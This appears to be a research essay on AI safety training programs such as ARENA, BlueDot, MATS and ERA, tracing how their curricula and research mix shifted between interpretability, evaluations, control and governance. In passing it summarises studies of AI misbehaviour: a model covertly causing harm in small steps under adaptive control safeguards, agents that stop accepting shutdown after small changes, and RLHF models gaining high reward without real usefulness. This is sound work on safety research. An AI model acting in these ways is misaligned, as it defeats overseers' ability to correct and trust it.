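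Buck and Nadeau (2022) wrote in *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* that the second round, in August 2022, would focus on skills for the kinds of alignment research that Redwood Research thought would do most to reduce existential risk. Like MIRI's summer program, MLAB had a research group teaching what it considered most useful. Redwood thought the bootcamp could also be valuable to theoretical researchers. That winter Redwood also ran REMIX (Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment), which was closer to a research project than a general engineering course. Participants investigated specific behaviours of language models.

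Other organisers reused MLAB's material. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* offered a two-week version, including interpretability and reinforcement learning, for people who could program in Python but had no machine learning experience. The successor that lasted longest was ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), founded by Callum McDougall. A study-group member's notes, *ARENA*, describe a curriculum based on MLAB's. Participants first wrote a program that renders images by tracing rays of light, which gave them practice with large arrays of numbers. They then studied image-recognition networks, methods that adjust a network during training, and networks that generate images.

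ARENA held its second program over six weeks in May and June 2023. After the fundamentals, participants studied transformers (the type of network used in language models) and mechanistic interpretability, then reinforcement learning, then training at scale, and finished with their own projects. By 2025, ARENA had added a week on evaluations and no longer had one on training at scale.

ARENA (2026) describes what 29 participants did in London that January and February. The optional first week covered neural networks. In the second week, participants reproduced results from well-known interpretability papers. One paper concerns "induction heads", parts of a transformer that help it predict how a phrase will continue if the phrase appeared earlier in the text. Another concerns which parts of a small language model make it choose "Mary" to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went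 to the store, John gave a drink to".

In the reinforcement learning week, participants programmed agents with two standard algorithms and then applied RLHF to a language model. They spent the next week on evaluations. ARENA told applicants they would write a multiple-choice benchmark and run it on current models with Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. They would then build language model agents and learn to draw out particular behaviour from them, with optional material on AI control methods. The last week was for individual projects.

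ARENA greatly expanded its material between that program and the next, which began in May 2026. A new chapter on "alignment science" includes exercises on emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. ARENA also added attribution graphs, which trace the internal steps behind an output, to the interpretability week. It added training on tasks whose answers a program can check to the reinforcement learning week, and a proper section on control to the evaluations week. ARENA said that safety techniques can become obsolete within months, and that it hoped to hire someone full-time to keep the curriculum focused on "the most in-demand skills".

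BlueDot had been teaching control for two years by this point. Much of the delay probably comes from the work involved. A course author can add a reading in an afternoon, but a bootcamp needs tested code and teaching assistants who understand it. ARENA's curriculum also depends on who is available to write it. McDougall, who wrote the alignment science chapter, works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, and two other staff members wrote the new reinforcement learning and control material. Bootcamps don't have research mentors as MATS does, but the supply of experts still limits what they can teach.

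### From syllabus to application

A few curricula are used far beyond the programs that produced them. BlueDot Impact lets local groups run their own versions of its courses, and TAISI, a group in Toronto, used a near-copy of the alignment curriculum for a fellowship. TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* describes a program built around Saturday sessions that teaches ARENA's material. On average, its participants estimated that they had about a 42% chance of finishing that curriculum alone. Older versions can also stay in use for years. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), a summer reading group at MIT, still has separate weeks on outer and inner alignment, two terms from Ngo's first published version that his late 2022 curriculum had largely replaced.

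The route from these courses into mentored programs is well documented. BlueDot designed its 2026 technical course to make people strong candidates for MATS, SPAR, ERA, Pivotal and ARENA, and its alumni have entered all five. ARENA (2025) lists among its own alumni MATS scholars and engineers at Apollo Research and METR, which both specialise in evaluations. BlueDot Impact's *Case for support* (2024) reports on the January 2022 cohort, of whom only 5% were working on AI safety when they began. Two years later, 37% were in AI safety roles that BlueDot considered impactful. There was no comparison group, and the field was hiring much more by 2024, so some participants would surely have found such work anyway.

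It is hard to show that a syllabus changes what people want to work on. If it does, the most likely way is by teaching them skills. Someone who has reproduced an interpretability result at ARENA has code to show an interpretability mentor and knows whether they enjoy the work. A newcomer interested in agent foundations got half an hour of reading from the late 2022 course and a suggestion to try some exercises. If thousands of people train in empirical work and few train in agent foundations, mentored programs should receive more applicants who are ready for empirical projects, even if none of them has a strong view about which research matters most. This is an inference, and testing it would require comparing the applications of people who took a course with those of similar people who did not.

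The shift toward machine learning could also reflect whom the programs selected. EA Cambridge expected its course to be most useful to people with backgrounds in mathematics, computer science or machine learning. In early 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, offered an eight-week course for people who already knew deep learning and wanted careers in empirical research. ARENA gives applicants a programming test. Because its training is useful for both safety work and general AI development, it tries to choose people who will work on safety. Of the 571 applicants to its May 2026 program, 27 started. Eight of the 26 who finished had come from AI safety jobs or fellowships, so some participants had already chosen their direction. People therefore sometimes attend a bootcamp after a mentored program.

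ARENA's surveys also suggest that teaching people a skill doesn't necessarily make them enthusiastic about using it. In the program ARENA (2026) describes, participants' average confidence in evaluations rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10, the highest final score of the three main technical weeks. Yet only one of the 26 participants chose evaluations as their favourite part, while nine chose interpretability and eight chose reinforcement learning. This was partly because participants found the evaluations exercises less polished. They also thought they could have learned that material on their own in 1.3 weeks, compared with 2.4 for interpretability.

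The number of units on a topic is an even weaker guide to what applicants will want. BlueDot's technical course has had one interpretability unit in every version since late 2022, so any large swing in applicants' interest after that must have some other cause. Participants have also asked for changes to the syllabus. One person at ARENA in 2026 asked whether the program should spend less time on mechanistic interpretability now that the industry's priorities were changing, and others requested more on control, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) and working with coding agents.

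## How did the research mix at MATS change?

In spring 2024 MATS decided that too many of its participants were working on mechanistic interpretability, two years before an ARENA participant asked whether the same was true of that bootcamp. The share of MATS participants working on interpretability of any kind fell from 44% in the winter 2023-24 cohort to about 18% in summer 2025. The share working on oversight and control rose from 17% to about 34%, while the share working on evaluations was just under a fifth in both cohorts. The earlier figures are MATS's own and the later ones come from a list of posters, so the comparison is a little rough. For cohorts before 2023, the best guide to the research mix is who the mentors were.

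### The first mentors

MATS, then short for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, began in autumn 2021 as a trial under one researcher, Evan Hubinger, who had written about corrigibility at MIRI's 2019 summer program. ozhang, evhub and Victor W (2021), in *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, reported that the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) had been running the trial for six weeks. MATS (2024) counts the trial as its first program, which makes summer 2022 the second.

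SERI (2022) advertised six mentors for that summer: Alex Gray, Beth Barnes, Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong. A seventh had joined by the time the program ran. According to MATS, the mentors' organisations included OpenAI, MIRI, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and two smaller groups, EleutherAI and Aligned AI. This first full cohort already had a mentor in evaluations as well as mentors in theory. Barnes worked on tests for dangerous abilities and later founded METR. Wentworth worked on theory, including which concepts any intelligent system would be likely to form.

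Theory was also well represented the following winter, for which MATS's *Winter 2023* records 58 participants. In October 2022, SERI (2022) named 17 mentors. They included Nate Soares, who had co-written MIRI's 2014 agenda; Andrew Critch, who had proved the bounded version of Löb's theorem; Vanessa Kosoy, who was developing a mathematical theory of learning agents; and Vivek Hebbar, who was working on agent foundations at MIRI. Neel Nanda was also on the list, for mechanistic interpretability, as was Owain Evans, whose MATS projects included capability evaluations.

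This list isn't a reliable basis for calculating shares. It omits Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher who mentored that winter, and includes Richard Ngo, who chose not to take anyone beyond the initial training. It also doesn't show how many people each mentor supervised. It does show that, seven years after MIRI's first retreat, someone who wanted to work on MIRI's kind of problem had several mentors to choose from.

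Several of those options disappeared in summer 2023. According to the *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, ten of that summer's 15 mentors had also mentored in the winter. Wentworth and Hebbar returned, but Soares, Critch, Kosoy and Armstrong did not. The five new mentors included Ethan Perez, an empirical researcher, and Jeffrey Ladish, whose projects demonstrated what models could be made to do.

This is also the first cohort with figures. It had 60 participants, and a third of their final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations, well ahead of the fifth that involved mechanistic interpretability. These are not shares of people, because MATS let a project count under more than one heading and some participants' work did not appear at the closing symposium.

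### Three percentages for one cohort

The next cohort, which had 63 participants and 16 new mentors, looked very different. In a discussion of the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said that 44% of participants were in interpretability, 18% in evaluations and demonstrations, 17% in oversight and control, 8% in agent foundations, and 3% in formal (proof-based) verification. He did not list areas for the remaining 10%. He described the cohort as the most dominated by empirical research up to then.

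Nanda's stream made up more than a third of the interpretability participants, assuming 44% of the cohort means about 28 people. He took 30 people into a month of remote training, which ended with a research sprint in pairs, and kept ten of them. Without his stream, interpretability would have had 18 of 53 participants, or 34%.

According to the retrospective, interpretability featured in 52% of the same cohort's closing presentations, and mechanistic interpretability in 37%. MATS gave the whole first day of the two-day symposium to interpretability.

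The gap between 52% and 37% is partly due to definitions, because the cohort's agendas also included "concept-based" interpretability, in which researchers try to explain models using concepts people recognise.

The gap between 52% and 44% is harder to explain, because one is a share of talks and the other a share of people. Joint talks should have pushed the share of talks down. Nanda's participants worked in pairs, and if each pair gave one talk, ten people would have produced five talks. The likelier reason is that a single talk can involve several areas. For example, MATS lists gradient routing among this cohort's research. This method controls which parts of a network learn from which data during training, so that a particular ability ends up in a known place. The researchers used it to make a model's internal representations easier to interpret, to remove unwanted abilities, and to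 supervise a learning agent. A talk on it could reasonably go under interpretability, robustness or oversight.

The 37% is the best figure to compare with the fifth of projects in summer 2023, since both describe mechanistic interpretability in participants' final work. By that measure, mechanistic interpretability's share nearly doubled in six months. MATS's later plans are given as shares of participants, so they should be compared with the 44%, which is also a share of participants.

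### The end of the common course

In summer 2023, MATS still prepared participants with four discussion sessions on Alignment 201, Ngo's advanced course. About a quarter of participants attended none, and only about 15% attended all four. The *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* attributes the low attendance to mentors, many of whom assigned their own reading. Some explicitly told participants to give the course a low priority. Participants rated the course 6.8 out of 10 on average.

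That winter MATS replaced the course with seven weekly discussions of AI strategy. The topics included how AGI might arise, how hard alignment is, what AI companies are doing, and which governance measures would reduce risk. Ngo had designed Alignment 201 for remote learners with varied backgrounds and limited time, and MATS saw no reason to assume the same material would be best for people doing full-time research in Berkeley. The discussions were not very successful either. The median participant attended four of the seven, more than half would have preferred fewer, and MATS decided to make them opt-in.

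After this change, MATS participants no longer had a common technical course. Nanda's trainees read papers on how small language models work and practised programming together, while other participants learned whatever their own projects required. The division of places among streams therefore determined nearly all of the technical content, somewhat more than it had when everyone was supposed to take the same course.

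### Did MATS cut interpretability?

In the May 2024 retrospective, MATS called mechanistic interpretability "relatively over-represented" and said it would give a larger share to evaluations, scalable oversight and control. When someone asked why the next cohort still had so many interpretability mentors, Kidd replied that MATS intended 35% of summer 2024 participants to work on interpretability, 17% on evaluations and demonstrations, and 27% on oversight and control.

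These numbers don't quite match the announcement. The three areas together had 79% of participants in the winter and have the same share in the plan. Interpretability falls by nine percentage points, oversight and control rises by ten, and evaluations falls by one. In practice, MATS was planning to move places from interpretability to oversight and control.

The planned cut also applied only to interpretability's share of the cohort, and the number of people working on it would rise slightly. MATS puts the summer 2024 cohort at about 90 people, so 35% would be about 32, compared with 28 the winter before. Oversight and control would go from about 11 people to 24. Kidd expected interpretability to remain the largest area. It was still the most popular among both applicants and potential mentors, so MATS was making this change against applicants' preferences.

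The change that summer is less clear. MATS mentions 40 mentors, at least four of them in governance, and work on mechanistic interpretability, evaluations and scalable oversight, but does not give each area's share. In a rough count from the public list, one of the mentors found that 11 of 39 mentors (28%) worked on mechanistic interpretability in a narrow sense, down from about 8 of 23 (35%) in the winter. Nanda objected that the number of participants matters much more than the number of mentors, since he had taken ten people himself.

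The research from that summer was varied. In evaluations, one team helped build RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts on seven machine learning research tasks. Given two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, but the experts were slightly ahead after eight hours. In control, another team studied how to safely use a model that might be trying to cause harm a little at a time, so that no single action gives it away. Their system kept a running estimate of whether the model was trustworthy and chose stricter or looser safeguards accordingly. Other participants worked on sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler pieces.

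For winter 2024-25, MATS sorted its mentors into five tracks: oversight and control, evaluations, interpretability, governance and strategy, and agency. The agency track covered agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems, ways for a system to learn human values, and "shard theory", which describes values as collections of influences that training has shaped. MATS accepted a smaller share of mentor applicants in interpretability than in evaluations or in oversight and control. But interpretability mentors took more participants each, so the area's share of places was higher than its share of mentors.

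The next cohort is much easier to measure because MATS (2025) lists the summer 2025 posters by track, with a sixth track for security. Of the 71 posters, 21 are in oversight and control, 14 in evaluations, 11 (15%) in interpretability, nine in agency, eight in governance and strategy, and eight in security. Interpretability posters had more authors than most, though, and a count of people is closer to what Kidd reported for the earlier cohort. The posters name 88 people, with 30 in oversight and control, 17 in evaluations and 16 in interpretability.

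| Cohort | What the figures count | Interpretability | Evaluations | Oversight and control | Agent foundations or agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Final projects, some counted twice | 20% (mechanistic only) | 33% | – | – |
| Winter 2023-24 | Participants | 44% | 18% | 17% | 8% |
| Summer 2024 | Participants, as planned | 35% | 17% | 27% | – |
| Summer 2025 | People named on posters | 18% | 19% | 34% | 10% |

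MATS had cut interpretability by 2025. The cohort had 98 participants, so the posters leave out about ten. Even if all ten had worked on interpretability, its share would have been 27%, down from 44% in winter 2023-24. The number of people working on it also fell, from about 28 to between 16 and 26, even though the cohort was about 50% larger.

Some interpretability work had moved to other tracks. One poster under evaluations describes how a participant located a model's concept of itself and altered it from the inside, which is interpretability by most definitions. Conversely, a poster in the interpretability track describes a search for biases in reward models that relied on other language models and did not examine any model's internals. But interpretability would have needed about 23 more people to reach 44% of the people named, and there are far fewer borderline cases than that.

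The interpretability label had also started to mean something different. Nanda supervised eight of the 16 people in the interpretability track. Two of the eight worked out which sentences in a model's "chain of thought", the written reasoning it produces before it answers, had most influence on the result. Nanda's description of his summer 2026 stream, on MATS's page for that cohort, includes "simpler black box methods" such as reading and editing this reasoning. He recommends whatever tool suits the problem. Someone who joined an interpretability stream in 2023 would probably have expected to spend much more time on a model's internal computations.

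### The merged tracks of 2026

MATS later stopped using these categories as its tracks. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's applications published that May, lists five tracks for summer 2026. MATS added two more for its first autumn cohort (MATS, 2026). It changed the names again for winter 2027, as listed in its *Find your fit in AI safety research*.

| Cohort | Tracks |
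|---|---|
| Winter 2024-25 | Oversight and control; evaluations; interpretability; governance and strategy; agency |
| Summer 2025 | The same five, plus security |
| Summer 2026 | Empirical; policy and strategy; technical governance; theory; compute infrastructure |
| Winter 2027 | Empirical; policy and governance; strategy and forecasting; theory; systems security; biosecurity; founding and field-building |

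MATS's web pages can be misleading about these dates. The summer 2026 page lists the seven newer tracks as current, although biosecurity and field-building only began that autumn. The summer 2024 page lists tracks that belong to 2026, such as "compute governance", but Kidd used quite different categories when he described the plan for that cohort.

The empirical track covers control, interpretability, scalable oversight, evaluations, red teaming and robustness, so it combines three of the older tracks: interpretability, evaluations, and oversight and control. Between winter 2023-24 and summer 2025, interpretability lost more than half of its share, while the share of oversight and control doubled. The combined share of the three tracks changed much less, from 79% of participants to 72% of the people named on posters, so the new label would have hidden most of this shift.

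The old series would be difficult to rebuild from the list of streams. Several mentors in the summer 2026 cohort shared a "megastream", which covered control, scalable oversight, model internals, model welfare and security. Researchers pitched projects to its participants in the first week, and the participants joined one in the second, so the list of streams couldn't show how many of them would end up in interpretability. Streams can also belong to several tracks. Seven of the nine biosecurity streams for winter 2027 also appear under the empirical track.

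The older areas still matter inside the program. *MATS fellow selection* groups the empirical streams into clusters that include interpretability, capability evaluations, and control and oversight. Interpretability streams gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight streams gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills. MATS could probably continue the series by publishing the number of participants in each cluster.

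### Was it interpretability first and evaluations second?

In summer 2023, a third of final projects at MATS were on evaluations and a fifth were on mechanistic interpretability. Barnes had already been a mentor there in summer 2022. Interpretability later overtook evaluations, and when its share then fell, the share for evaluations did not rise. This pattern does not fit the popular account of technical AI safety, in which newcomers first flocked to interpretability and then moved on to evaluations.

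The figures also don't clearly show a shift from evaluations to interpretability and then to oversight and control. The evidence for the move from evaluations to interpretability comes from two consecutive cohorts that MATS measured in different ways, and Nanda's ten participants made a large difference to the second. If a few mentors had been available in the other half of the year, the order might have been reversed. Before summer 2023 there are no shares, only lists of mentors in which theory, evaluations and interpretability all appear.

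The later move from interpretability to oversight and control is much better supported, because it is large, it appears in counts of both people and posters, and MATS had announced it in advance. For evaluations, the safest conclusion is that their share changed little after 2023, while the number of people working on them rose from about 11 to at least 17. Even this depends on how projects were labeled. For example, the summer 2025 security track included a project to measure how much money AI agents could make by exploiting flaws in blockchain programs. MATS would probably have counted that project as an evaluation two years earlier.

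### The dispute over legible work

When MATS published its summer 2023 figures, a commenter objected that the concentration on evaluations and mechanistic interpretability seemed to confirm a worry about "Goodharting", which means pursuing something measurable at the expense of the real goal. These projects give quick feedback, and outsiders can easily see whether they have succeeded. The commenter thought that more speculative and neglected agendas were losing out. Asked what the shares should have been, they suggested about half the actual figures or less, especially for evaluations. That would mean roughly 17% or less for evaluations and 10% or less for mechanistic interpretability.

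Kidd disagreed. He said MATS was mainly a program for prosaic alignment, so most of its research should be prosaic. He thought that projects which often "touch reality" usually had the best chance of reducing the risk of catastrophe. MATS supported speculative agendas for their "exploration value", because one of them might change how the field thinks, and as a hedge in case the main approaches failed. He noted that the same cohort had included agent foundations, cooperative AI, an early form of activation engineering, and "cyborgism", in which researchers work closely with language models to speed up their own thinking. He conceded that funders' preferences had some effect on the choice of mentors, and asked for help finding funders for riskier work.

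The commenter had wanted less of both evaluations and mechanistic interpretability. In the next cohort, evaluations fell to 18% of talks, but mechanistic interpretability rose to 37%. MATS later decided to reduce interpretability, but this did not settle the dispute either, because most of the places went to oversight and control, where researchers also run experiments and get quick results.

In December 2024 Wentworth, who had been a mentor in three MATS cohorts, made a similar criticism of the whole field. He compared the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. He thought most researchers had chosen problems that were easy to make progress on over those most likely to decide whether humanity survives. In his hypothetical example, one newcomer spends months on a very hard problem, correctly concludes that she has got nowhere, and switches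 to governance. Another works on debate between AI systems, gets some small but tangible results, and carries on. If this happens often enough, the field fills up with people who chose easier problems, even though nobody intended it. Wentworth proposed recruiting people with much stronger technical backgrounds, at about the level of a postdoctoral physicist, who might make progress on the hard problems.

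Kidd's 2023 reply contains one answer to this. If theories that are never tested by experiment are likely to be wrong, regular work with real models is quite valuable, even when the immediate problem is modest. Nanda made a related point in 2024, arguing that some alignment research requires direct access to the most advanced models. The easier problems also aren't obviously less important. Control research, for example, plans for the possibility that alignment will fail, and a safeguard that works for a few critical years could matter a great deal.

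Empirical research could be valuable for these reasons and still attract more people than it should, so they don't show that Wentworth was wrong about the incentives. Some of MATS's survey results fit his account. At the end of summer 2023, 75% of participants regarded their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field, and it was still the most common obstacle the following winter. The number who named it fell during the winter program, and the retrospective suggests that participants had concentrated on publishable projects instead of changing direction repeatedly. That was sensible for their careers, but it is also the behaviour Wentworth worried about. However, MATS staff said in 2023 that some mentors deliberately played down results and encouraged participants to change direction often, to develop better judgment.

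Wentworth's mechanism also fits MATS less well than it fits independent researchers. His first newcomer could change fields whenever she liked, whereas MATS participants join a stream before they start, and only a few switch. The research mix therefore depends mostly on which mentors MATS accepts and how many places it gives them. If the pull toward easier problems affected the program, it probably did so earlier, by influencing who became an established researcher and what they worked on.

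The balance matters because MATS is large relative to the field. In winter 2023-24 it had about 60 participants, and it estimated that the field had roughly 500 technical researchers. It worried that supporting too many mentors of one kind could unintentionally steer the field.

### What remained of theory

Agent foundations had 8% of participants in winter 2023-24, or about five people, and formal verification had about two. The application questions show how different these streams were from the rest. David "davidad" Dalrymple, who mentored work on provably safe AI, asked applicants for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines continuous change, sudden jumps and chance. Nanda asked his applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and show him their progress.

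Some of the resulting theory was close to MIRI's old interests. MATS lists a paper by Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna on whether an agent that accepts being shut down in one environment will also accept it in a slightly different one. They proved that it will for two kinds of agent. They also found natural cases in which an arbitrarily small change produces an agent that never shuts down, so in general, good behaviour in testing does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

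Other participants applied theory to the training of language models. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso studied RLHF, where the learned reward always contains some error. Developers usually limit the damage by penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The three researchers proved that if very large errors are rare enough, relaxing the penalty can make the model arbitrarily useful. If such errors are more common, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. They then measured some real reward models, in which very large errors appeared to be rare enough.

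By summer 2025 even decision theory had become partly experimental. One of the nine agency posters MATS lists is about "acausal" interactions, in which agents that can't communicate still affect each other's choices because each can predict what the other will do. Barasz and colleagues had studied a similar situation by proving theorems about programs such as FairBot. For the poster, MATS participant Tim Chan tested how well language models predict one another. Two posters from Ngo's stream were more traditional. One proposed mathematical foundations for a theory of agency that would apply at any scale, from parts of a mind to groups of agents.

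Abram Demski, who had attended MIRI's second summer program in 2016 and then joined its staff, mentored a summer 2026 stream in agent foundations on when people can justifiably trust AI systems. Demski told applicants that their suitability was roughly their skill in philosophy multiplied by their skill in mathematics. Even a good philosopher would struggle to write or check proofs with almost no mathematics, and a good mathematician with no philosophy might not see which theorems were worth proving. Each week, participants had an hour alone with Demski and two hours in a group, and they were to settle on a topic by the second week.

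ARC also wanted people with a strong mathematical background for its stream that summer, but the stream was about trained networks. ARC is looking for a systematic, theoretically grounded way to explain how a neural network produces its behaviour. This work might well have counted as interpretability in Kidd's 2024 categories. A theory track can therefore stay the same size, or even grow, while fewer people work on agent foundations.

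The program's name has also changed. By 2023 "Alignment Theory" had become "Alignment & Theory", and *MATS fellow selection* expands the initials as Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. For winter 2027, MATS lists six theory streams and more than 30 empirical ones. Demski's stream is not among them. Four of the six theory streams also appear in the empirical track, so only ARC's and Ngo's are in theory alone.

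## Why did governance come late to technical programs?

Governance came late only to technical programs. GovAI took its first fellows in 2019, two years before MATS began as a trial. In summer 2024, MATS listed four governance mentors among about 40. By then, people who wanted to work on AI policy could already choose among several specialised fellowships. Kidd, the MATS co-director, said that MATS had wanted more governance research since late 2022 but had struggled to find mentors. A critic replied that MATS picks its own mentors and participants, so it chooses its mix of topics.

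### Fellowships that specialised in governance

When GovAI launched its fellowship, its researchers were working on export controls, technical standards and a "windfall clause", a promise by AI companies to share much of their profits if they ever captured a huge part of the world economy. The fellowship had five places in its first summer, and GovAI planned two cohorts for 2020. It has since grown much larger. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) lists 36 fellows for January to April, and its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) lists another 16 in Washington. GovAI also has an "applied track" for work other than traditional research. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, the organisations that proposed projects for this track in summer 2026 included the UK's AI Security Institute and FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit.

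Since 2022, Washington has had policy fellowships that need offices to host their fellows, but not necessarily senior researchers with an agenda. Open Philanthropy recommended about $2.9 million that year for a Technology Policy Fellowship on AI and biosecurity, and reported that the first 15 fellows took full-time placements in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a similar fellowship. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* (2023) called Horizon a "year-old nonprofit" that November, and Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) puts its community at more than 100 fellows and alumni. Georgetown University's *Alumni Profiles* describes one fellow, Brian O'Neil, who worked at several biotech startups, took a master's degree in biological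 threats, and was to start at a security think tank before moving to the executive branch.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, started its fellowship in July 2024. Net Impact's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) AI Policy Fellowship* advertised a $15,000 stipend and two opening weeks in Washington, with a preference for early- and mid-career professionals. IAPS took twelve fellows for three months. Two of them studied how well world powers could monitor each other's AI development under a treaty. Another designed a privacy-conscious way to audit how people use AI systems. Jamie Bernardi, a co-founder of BlueDot Impact, worked on agreements that would give defence agencies early access to AI developers' systems.

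ERA, in Cambridge, trains people in both technical safety and governance, so it is the most useful comparison for MATS. The table shows how many fellows ERA lists in each track.

| ERA track | Summer 2024 | Summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | 8 | 9 |
| Technical governance | 11 | 9 |
| AI governance | 9 | 12 |
| Both governance tracks together | 20 of 28 (71%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |

Three of the nine governance fellows in 2024 studied punitive damages or strict liability, under which a developer would have to pay for harm even if it had not been careless. Another evaluated mechanisms that would let AI chips destroy themselves. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* includes a project on whether nuclear inspectors' methods would work for AI and another on China's efforts to make its own advanced chip-printing machines.

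ERA's technical governance track is broad, and MATS would probably have classified some of its projects differently. In 2024 one fellow studied whether different attacks on language models exploit the same mechanisms, another tested how well models resist persuasive text, and a third used code execution to make models more "faithful". If all three counted as technical safety, 17 of ERA's 28 fellows (61%) would still be in governance.

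Many people pass through more than one of these programs, so adding up the cohorts would overstate the number of newcomers to governance. Heramb Podar, Brandon Sayler and Patrick Fitz had all been ERA fellows before they joined GovAI's 2026 winter cohort. Severin Field went from ERA in 2024 to IAPS in 2026. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* also lists a fellow who had just finished a GovAI winter fellowship.

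### The search for mentors at MATS

In spring 2024 Kidd described how MATS had tried to add governance. In winter 2022-23 it supported Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo and offered support to several other researchers. Neither Ngo nor Kokotajlo took participants beyond the initial training. For summer 2023, MATS approached seven possible mentors in governance and strategy, but only one was interested. It tried again that winter with little success.

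MATS then searched more widely for its next two cohorts. It contacted 25 researchers in governance, policy and national security and asked them to tell their colleagues. It heard from seven more people who might mentor, some of whom may have been those colleagues. Kidd reported that MATS had four governance mentors for summer 2024 so far, or six including two people who worked mainly on value alignment, which is how to make AI systems act on human values.

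Kidd thought governance mentors were harder to find partly because other fellowships were already making good use of them. He named the programs at GovAI, IAPS, Horizon, ERA and the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. He said that if ERA disappeared, MATS would try to support many of ERA's governance mentors. Money did not limit that summer's plans, and MATS would expand its governance work if more suitable mentors came forward.

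He also suggested that some governance researchers might not want to be associated with MATS, which had "alignment" in its name and operated in Berkeley among rationalists and longtermists. Rationalists try to improve their own reasoning, and many write on LessWrong, the forum where this discussion took place. Longtermists give great weight to how present decisions affect the distant future. MATS was considering ways to support researchers who preferred to keep their distance from these communities.

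This worry is plausible for people with careers in government. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* criticised Horizon for its ties to effective altruism and pointed out that some fellows had worked on policies that mattered to the movement. But Horizon continued to find fellows and offices to host them. Kidd offered the explanation only as a possibility. Knowing how much it mattered would require a survey of the researchers who declined.

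Kidd added that MATS had long supported work useful to policymakers, such as capability evaluations, demonstrations of dangerous abilities and research on cooperation between AI systems. MATS did not call any of this governance, although some of it might have fitted ERA's technical governance track. Part of the difference between the two programs therefore comes from how they label their work.

### Was the mix a choice?

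The critic, who worked in AI policy and admitted that this might bias them, thought MATS was changing too slowly. In a survey, MATS participants had mostly wanted to meet frontier labs at a career fair. Kidd had explained that most participants were working on agendas for which the labs had world-leading teams. The critic replied that MATS had influenced these interests by selecting both the participants and the mentors, and that it could have given more weight to applicants interested in governance.

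The critic's main example was ERA, which planned for two-thirds of its 2024 fellows to work on governance or technical governance and ended up with slightly more. The critic would have liked MATS to move to a similar split. They argued that frontier labs were already popular and could pay for the best technical people, so another program that trained researchers for the labs added less than one that trained people for policy. The critic did welcome the news that MATS had contacted 25 possible governance mentors.

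MATS would have found it very difficult to copy ERA's split that summer. It had about 90 participants and 40 mentors, or a little over two participants per mentor. With two-thirds of its participants in governance, it would have needed about 27 mentors for those 60 people at the same ratio, but it had only four governance mentors. Unless MATS had become much smaller, Kidd was right that it could not have reached ERA's proportions in a single year.

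It is less clear that MATS did all it could earlier. It approached seven people for summer 2023 and 25 for the following year's programs, and the larger search found more mentors. Governance may also have become more attractive in the meantime, since governments were setting up their own AI institutes. Still, a wider search in 2022 or 2023 might have produced a few more mentors. MATS acknowledged in 2024 that it had concentrated on technical research and left governance out, which suggests that it chose this focus more than that it lacked governance mentors.

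Competing fellowships can't fully explain the failures of 2023 either. IAPS had not yet started its fellowship, and Horizon mostly needs host offices rather than research supervisors. GovAI and ERA competed more directly because they use researchers as supervisors, and GovAI had done so for four years.

ERA and MATS also need different things from their mentors. In 2024 ERA admitted fellows first, helped them develop project ideas and then paired them with mentors. MATS chose its mentors first and then selected participants to suit them. A policy researcher who could advise a fellow on liability law might not have a research agenda that several newcomers could join. ERA's method probably makes it easier to offer a new subject, though fellows may benefit less from a mentor's existing research.

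Even so, ERA treated its mix as partly dependent on the supply of mentors. When a former research manager asked why it had dropped biosecurity, climate change and nuclear war in 2024, ERA replied that Cambridge was ideal for finding mentors and research managers with expertise in AI, and that its AI alumni had been successful. The former manager pointed out that the Cambridge institutes had been there for years, so they could not explain the change in 2024. There had also been more AI fellows than others, they had been more senior on average, and AI jobs had become more common. Another former manager thought London might be a better place for AI governance. This argument was about the move to AI as a whole, but it is also relevant to MATS, because a supply of local mentors makes a topic possible without showing why a program chose it.

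The later figures don't show whether MATS had few governance mentors because they were scarce or because it preferred technical work. About a tenth of its mentors were in governance in summer 2024, and governance and strategy had 11% of the posters in summer 2025. MATS still did not resemble ERA, despite two years of looking for mentors and growing interest from the people it asked. Answering the question would require knowing how many qualified governance mentors applied to MATS and how many it turned down. The most reasonable reading is that a lack of mentors kept governance very small in 2023, but that MATS had not searched widely before then because it preferred technical work.

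### MIRI's governance fellowship

MIRI used its own staff as mentors, so it did not have to look for outside ones. In December 2025 its Technical Governance Team announced an eight-week fellowship for 2026. Fellows would receive $1,200 a week and work remotely after a week in Berkeley. William Brewer and Peter Barnett wrote in the announcement that fellows would spend the first week choosing a project from the team's list or designing a related one, and the other seven weeks carrying it out.

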